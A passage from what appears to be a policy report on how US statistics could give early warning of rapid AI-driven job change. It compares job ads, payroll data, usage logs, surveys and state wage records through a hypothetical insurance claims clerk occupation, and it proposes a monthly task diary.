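That is about 225 people per group keeping a diary for a week, though in practice the study would need more because one person's days resemble each other. Households without a subscription could still use free chatbots, so the comparison would probably understate the effect.

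## Which methods could give early warning of rapid change?

Researchers reported the gap in young workers' employment in August 2025, almost three years after it began to open. A useful warning has to come early enough for employers, governments and students to respond, be right most of the time, and identify who is affected. These aims conflict because waiting for more data makes mistakes less likely but delays the warning, and looking at narrower groups identifies the affected workers more precisely but leaves less data on each group.

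Suppose an analyst checks 400 occupations every month and accepts the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm for each. Two occupations really are changing fast, and the test catches 80 percent of such changes:

true alarms = 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 a month

false alarms = 398 × 0.05 ≈ 20 a month

Only about 7 percent of the alarms would be right. If the analyst waited for the same alarm two months in a row, there would be about 1.3 true alarms and one false alarm a month, so more than half would be right. That assumes errors in different months are unrelated, and many are not. For example, when a large employer changes its job titles, the data for every later month are distorted too. A second instrument with different errors often protects better against false alarms than another month of the same data.

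### An occupation that loses 2 percent of its work each month

A hypothetical occupation consists of 400,000 insurance claims clerks, 30,000 of them aged 22 to 25. From January 2027, AI takes over another 2 percent of their original task hours each month, reaching 24 percent by December. Insurers normally hire 12,000 people from the youngest group each year, but they stop in January and dismiss nobody. By December, headcount is down by only 3 percent, and the remaining clerks fill the freed hours with something else.

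An instrument's delay matters more the faster the change is:

change since the measurement = monthly rate × months of delay

AI would have taken over another 4 percent of the clerks' work after a two-month delay and another 36 percent after 18 months.

AI companies would have the first evidence, because requests about insurance claims would appear in their records in January. A firm that published continuously could reveal the change within weeks, but Google's first release took about three months, so a public sign might come in April or May. If insurers connected their claims software directly to an AI model, Google's published data would miss the change, because the data exclude paid connections of that kind. A product launch or a change in the labeling software could also cause a false alarm. Bick and colleagues find that classifications of chat logs assign too many conversations to generic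 activities that span many occupations, so a rise that seemed to come from claims clerks could come from other office workers.

Job ads could show the hiring stop as early as February. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026), a guide to US sources from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, describes the National Labor Exchange, a database of online job postings that is updated daily. The database leaves out jobs that employers fill through referrals. In one 2024 analysis, between 18 and 22 percent of online listings were for jobs the employer never intended to fill, and such ads could hide a fall in real vacancies. In job ads, an ordinary hiring freeze after a year of costly storms would also look the same as one caused by AI.

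Payroll data would take longer. The ADP sample would include about 11,000 of the clerks, roughly 800 of them in the youngest group. If hiring is normally spread evenly over the year, that group would be 10 percent smaller by March, and the figures would be published in May. But if insurers recruit mainly in the summer, after graduation, the drop might not be clear until the autumn. With so few young clerks in the sample, a hiring freeze at one big insurer could also look like a change in the whole occupation.

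Weekly unemployment claims are among the most timely official figures, but they would leave out many of the graduates whom the insurers never hired. Beech notes that job seekers without recent employment often don't qualify for benefits.

Household surveys include too few claims clerks to give early warning of a drop in hiring. According to an April 2026 report to Congress by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, each respondent to the Current Population Survey now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. The survey would include about 114 claims clerks, and the 12,000 missing hires would reduce that number by three or four. The quarterly Real-Time Population Survey would include about nine clerks.

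That quarterly survey could detect a broader change. If AI were taking over work at the same rate in jobs held by a quarter of all workers, it would have taken over 1 percent of all work hours by February 2027. That is four times the smallest change in reported time savings that the survey can usually detect. Bick and colleagues published their May 2026 results in August, so the February results might be out by May.

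A quarterly survey can also produce sudden changes that are hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) cites a May 2026 paper that found about 45 percent of workers using generative AI, and an August update that put the figure at 40.5 percent. The drop could mean that some workers had stopped using AI or that the researchers had changed their method.

The ATUS would collect four or five weekday diaries from the clerks in all of 2027, and the results would appear in mid-2028. Even if AI affected a quarter of the workforce and those workers left earlier by exactly the time it saved them, the average cut over the year would be about 50 minutes a day, just below the 52-minute threshold.

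| Instrument and frequency | Claims clerks covered | First public sign | Evidence of AI's role? | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure index, irregular | All, as one score | Before 2027, but with no date attached | Only potential use | Exposed jobs that never change |
| Online job ads, daily | Employers that advertise online | February 2027 | No | Ordinary hiring freeze |
| Usage logs, irregular | Users of one firm's products | April or May 2027 | Yes, but no link to jobs | Product launch or new labels |
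| Monthly task diary (proposed) | 250 | April 2027 | Yes | Change in who takes part |
| Payroll data (ADP), monthly | About 11,000 | May 2027 to autumn | No | Freeze at one large employer |
| Real-Time Population Survey, quarterly | About 9 | None for clerks alone | Yes, from recall | New question wording |
| State wage records with occupations (proposed), quarterly | Nearly all | August or September 2027 | No | Employers recoding jobs |
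| Current Population Survey, monthly | About 114 | None for clerks alone | No | Chance |
| ATUS, annual | 4 or 5 weekday diaries | None for clerks alone | Not for separate job tasks | Chance |

The instruments that show change earliest give the least information about who is affected. A job ad doesn't identify the graduate who would have filled the post, and a usage log doesn't identify the worker who used to do the task.

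### Warnings in earlier shocks

Official statistics picked up the pandemic's effect on jobs within days. On March 26, 2020, the Labor Department reported 3.3 million new unemployment claims in one week, almost five times the previous record. The monthly jobs report was slower, showing a loss of only 701,000 jobs for March because it counted people on payrolls around March 12, before most businesses closed. In April the Census Bureau began the Household Pulse Survey, which asked people about work and income every week, although only a few percent of those it contacted answered. The Real-Time Population Survey also began in 2020, so it was already running when Bick and colleagues used it to ask about AI in 2024.

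The pandemic was an easy test because everybody knew the cause and millions of people lost their jobs at once. Import competition from China resembles AI more closely, since it was gradual, affected some jobs far more than others, and coincided with other changes. Monthly figures promptly showed the loss of nearly 3 million US manufacturing jobs between the end of 2000 and the end of 2003, but a recession had begun in 2001 and factories were also automating. *The China Syndrome*, the best-known study of the effect, by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, was published only in 2013. It attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007 to Chinese imports. Yank-Jacobs notes that the effects of this shock are still in dispute, and Beech considers the data available during past trade shocks inadequate.

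Exposure scores contributed to a famous false alarm. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The estimate described what technology might do, but many people read it as a forecast of job losses. Ten years later, US payrolls had grown by about 20 million people.

The fall in young workers' employment since 2022 could be a real warning or another false one. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that at a Senate hearing in July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center said some of the hiring slowdown may predate generative AI. A government that waited for economists to settle this would act at least four years after the decline began, but one that acted on the first payroll study might have discouraged students from entering jobs where vacancies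 were scarce for reasons other than AI.

### Forecasts and fixed thresholds

A government could decide in advance to act when a measure crosses a set level, for example when AI assists 10 percent of all work hours. Choosing the level requires some idea of when the measure will reach it, and forecasters have a poor record. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it reached $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by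 the end of the year, but it scored 94 percent by September.

If officials expected AI to cross their threshold in 2030 and it crossed it in 2027, the warning would come before they had a response ready. A threshold on a test like FrontierMath would also stop being informative once AI had answered nearly every question.

These errors are in forecasts of what AI can do and what customers pay for it, so they don't show that forecasts of job losses are also too low. According to EconoTimes, the task force run by the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the chipmaker NVIDIA found no mass unemployment from AI in current data. A warning threshold that assumed employment would fall as AI's test scores rose would already have produced a false alarm.

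Officials could instead set thresholds for the speed of change, for which percentage points per month would be a better measure than doubling time. Among the claims clerks, AI's share of the work grows by 2 percentage points a month, so it doubles from 2 to 4 percent in one month, from 4 to 8 in two, and from 8 to 16 in four. An alarm triggered by a doubling within a month would go off in February and then stay silent for the rest of the year, even though AI would still be taking over work at the same pace. Officials could also review the thresholds every few months, as forecasts change.

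There may be little time to give a warning. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* contrasts economists who expect modest near-term effects on employment with AI developers and other economists who warn of large effects within one to five years. If the second group is right, a survey that needs three years of data both before and after a change is too slow to give early warning.

### How AI researchers divide their time

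AI could also speed up its own development, and changes in how AI researchers spend their time might reveal this before other occupations felt the effects. A researcher's week includes choosing experiments, writing code, waiting for computers and interpreting results. Speeding up one of these helps only as much as its share of the total allows:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − share + share ÷ speedup of that activity)

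If coding takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the researcher completes the same work about 1.56 times as fast, and coding falls to about 6 percent of their time. If AI made coding instantaneous, the overall speedup would rise only to 1.67. A diary from before the change would therefore show the limit on this speedup, and later diaries would show how close researchers were to it.

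No AI company appears to have published time diaries of its researchers. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work and that it raised their productivity by about 50 percent. These are recall estimates from people whose employer makes Claude. Anthropic's later count of agent hours doesn't show how staff divide their time either.

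A diary doesn't require anyone to give up AI, unlike METR's trials. A monthly diary survey of 200 researchers could show whether they were spending less time on coding and more on choosing experiments and checking agents' work. It would also need to count finished experiments. Otherwise a company that had hired more managers would look the same as one whose research had sped up. AI companies might refuse to take part because the answers could reveal their plans to competitors, but an outside body could collect the diaries and publish averages across several companies.

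### AI questions in federal surveys

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes three monthly questions for the CPS. Interviewers would ask whether people had used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. The CPS already records employment and hours, so researchers could compare these between users and non-users.

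The survey could usually detect a monthly change in AI use of less than 1 percentage point across the whole workforce, but among the 114 claims clerks it could only detect a change of about 18 points or more. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that the sample is too small for many occupations and that the answers couldn't establish what AI caused. It also proposes a longer yearly questionnaire that asks how many hours AI saves, but this would be too slow to give early warning and would have the same problems with recall.

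The CPS also has to keep its existing figures reliable. Its response rate has fallen from just over 90 percent to the upper 60s in 15 years. BLS says it now takes two months of data to confirm a change of 0.18 percentage points in the unemployment rate, up from one month twenty years ago. BLS wants to let people answer online, and proposes running a second survey of 45,000 households a month alongside the official one for about 18 months to see whether people answer differently online. It estimates the plan would cost about $60 million a year.

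Adding online answers could cause a false alarm about AI. People who prefer to answer online may use AI more than those who prefer an interviewer, so if the Census Bureau added AI questions and online answers at the same time, AI use could seem to jump. The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026) quotes the bureau's goal of phasing in changes in 2027 and 2028, years when an early-warning system would need consistent figures. In its April report, BLS mentioned measuring AI's effects only as an opportunity for a larger redesign in the coming years.

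The statement that accompanied the 2026 federal budget "encourages BLS to evaluate the impact of artificial intelligence on the economy", including job losses, but sets no deadline. On March 5, nine U.S. senators, led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, urged the agencies to act on it. They suggested adding AI questions to the Current Population Survey (CPS), the long-running surveys that follow groups of young Americans through life, and the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which counts vacancies, hires and departures. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it was reviewing the letter.

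Researchers disagree about adding questions to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Goldschlag recommends asking employers how many hires and layoffs are due to AI, which would give a timely count. The Foundation for American Innovation opposes a proposal by senators to add workers' occupations and wages, because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month and a longer form could drive some away.

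Money is another obstacle. In a letter of April 21, 2026, a group of U.S. senators asked the appropriations committees for $10 million to enlarge the Current Population Survey's sample, $20 million to modernize the survey, and $8 million for AI questions in the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. The $20 million is a third of what the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) says its plan would cost each year. BLS budget documents show its staff falling from 2,019 in 2025 to 1,773 in 2026, with almost the same budget.

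Two bills would go further. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, would add AI questions to federal surveys and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The disclosure rule would not apply to the claims clerks' employers, because they dismissed nobody. According to a 2026 summary from Senator Mark Kelly's office, the AI DATA Act would give the ATUS an explicit legal basis and add quarterly AI questions to the Census Bureau's business survey for ten years. The legal basis would make the ATUS harder to cancel but would not enlarge its sample. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

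### Occupations in state wage records

Nearly all US employers report their employees' earnings to their state each quarter for unemployment insurance. Most states don't ask for occupation or hours. If they did, the records would cover nearly all 400,000 claims clerks and include people who left for another occupation. The hours would also show if the working week got shorter, which a headcount wouldn't show.

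The main objection is that employers would have the extra work of matching their job titles to official codes. Mistakes could cause false alarms, for instance if a large insurer relabeled its claims clerks as customer service agents. Beech points out that wage records leave out independent contractors, and that the federal data set built from them appears four to six months late, so figures for January to March 2027 would come out in August or September. The records would also contain nothing about AI, so researchers would still need exposure scores or adoption rates.

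The states control these records, so progress is uneven. Beech reports that a growing number already collect extra details such as job titles and hours. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that Congress could require the change, pay for it or offer the states a common standard. A House committee's draft for the 2027 budget recommends that the Labor Department develop such a standard.

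### Data from AI companies and employers

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Labor Department in July 2025 to set up a hub for research on AI and work. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) quoted an official in April who expected the hub to open in "the coming months". The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page names 41 founding partners but describes the hub in the future tense. In August, acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the companies sharing data and that the findings would be public (Axios, *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026).

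In December, the SCSP–NVIDIA task force recommended a labor data partnership under the Labor Department, run by BLS. SCSP and NVIDIA are founding partners of the hub, so the recommendation suggests that the hub was not yet doing this job.

The hub's list of partners is promising for early warning. It includes the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn, and Handshake, which helps students find work, so the hub could detect a sharp fall in vacancies for junior workers. The payroll and staffing software firms UKG, Workday and Deel are also partners. ADP and Anthropic are not, although much of the evidence about young workers comes from combining ADP's payroll records with data on the use of Claude.

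The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns that voluntary data may be unrepresentative, because companies with sensitive effects on their workforce may decline to share theirs. The Workforce Transparency Act would keep sharing voluntary. According to a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, companies could submit up to two years of past data on AI use by task, which would provide a baseline, and agencies could not hold participation against them. A rival bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make employers report layoffs, hiring and unfilled positions that are substantially due to AI. Because it includes unfilled positions, it would cover the claims clerks' case, but an insurer would have to decide for itself whether AI was the reason. Neither bill appears to have become law.

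Goldschlag proposes that AI companies share their customer records with the statistical agencies, which could match them to data on the same businesses and see directly whether those that buy AI services hire fewer people. AI companies would have to trust the government with their customer lists, and the records would miss workers who use AI on a personal account.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard already combines payroll records with exposure scores and data on the use of Claude. No official source in the US offers anything comparable. But the dashboard depends on data from two companies, either of which could stop supplying it, and it doesn't cover hours or unpaid work.

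An early warning also needs to be credible. Trump fired the previous BLS commissioner in 2025, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data, and Sonderling told Axios that many people no longer trust the agency. Brett Matsumoto, whom the Senate confirmed as commissioner in August 2026, told senators that falling response rates threaten the future reliability of surveys. He plans to research alternative data and wants to improve the measurement of AI's effects. If those data come mainly from companies that sell AI, the agency may struggle to convince people that its warnings, or the lack of them, are impartial.

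### Efforts in other countries

Danish employers report earnings, hours and occupations every month, as supporters of better American wage records want employers there to do. But Humlum and Vestergaard didn't publish their study of Danish records through December 2024 until 2026. Good records provide early warning only if somebody analyzes them and publishes the results quickly. If Denmark published an official monthly update comparing workplaces that encourage AI with those that don't, it would probably have the best official warning system in the world.

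Britain has a fast survey of businesses but has had trouble with its survey of households. Its Office for National Statistics surveys firms every two weeks, a practice it began in the pandemic, and asks some of them about AI. In October 2023 it suspended its main household employment estimates because too few people were answering. BLS cites the experience of Britain, Germany and Canada as a reason to test online answers in a parallel survey first. Yank-Jacobs quotes Pedro Serodio, an economist who studies AI and British jobs, as saying that national statistics were not designed to track changes in tasks every month.

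South Korea's central bank asked about individual tasks in a 2025 survey, which gives the country a baseline if the bank repeats the survey. The European Union's main survey of AI use by businesses is annual, and the next European time-use diaries are probably years away.

### A monthly task diary

A task diary could close the gap between usage logs, which appear early but don't identify workers, and payroll data, which identify workers but not AI. It would need 40 occupations, half of them highly exposed to AI, with 250 workers in each. Every month, each worker would record two randomly chosen working days, using the steps and task list of the minimal diary described earlier. That makes 500 diary days a month for each occupation. If the share of the day that workers spend on the affected tasks has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, then:

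smallest detectable change = 2.8 × 20 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 3.5 points

Among the claims clerks, AI would have taken over 4 percent of the work by February, so a comparison with December would usually reveal the change. With 40 occupations and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each, there would be about two false alarms a month. Waiting for the March diaries to confirm the change would reduce these to roughly one a year, if the errors were unrelated, and the organizers could announce the result in mid-April.

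The diary would produce 240,000 diary days a year. BLS's estimate for its parallel survey gives an upper limit for the cost of each. Spreading $60 million over 540,000 household interviews a year comes to $111 an interview, although that sum also pays for other parts of the plan. An online diary might cost $40 a day, half of it as payment to the worker:

240,000 × $40 = $9.6 million a year

240,000 × $111 ≈ $27 million a year

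The lower figure is close to the $10 million that senators requested to enlarge the CPS sample, and the higher one is about 4 percent of the BLS budget.

The largest weakness is the choice of occupations. If claims clerks were not among the 40, the diary would miss changes in their work, so the organizers should keep enough money in reserve to add an occupation within weeks when job ads or usage logs change suddenly. They would also have to follow people who lose their jobs and recruit recent graduates, because a sample of current workers would miss layoffs and falls in hiring. People who take part for a long time may become unusually aware of their AI use, or get bored and record less. Replacing a twelfth of the sample each month would limit both problems.

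A university or research institute could probably start collecting diaries sooner than BLS, which needs White House approval for new questions. A baseline for a change that began in January 2027 would require diaries from December 2026 or earlier.
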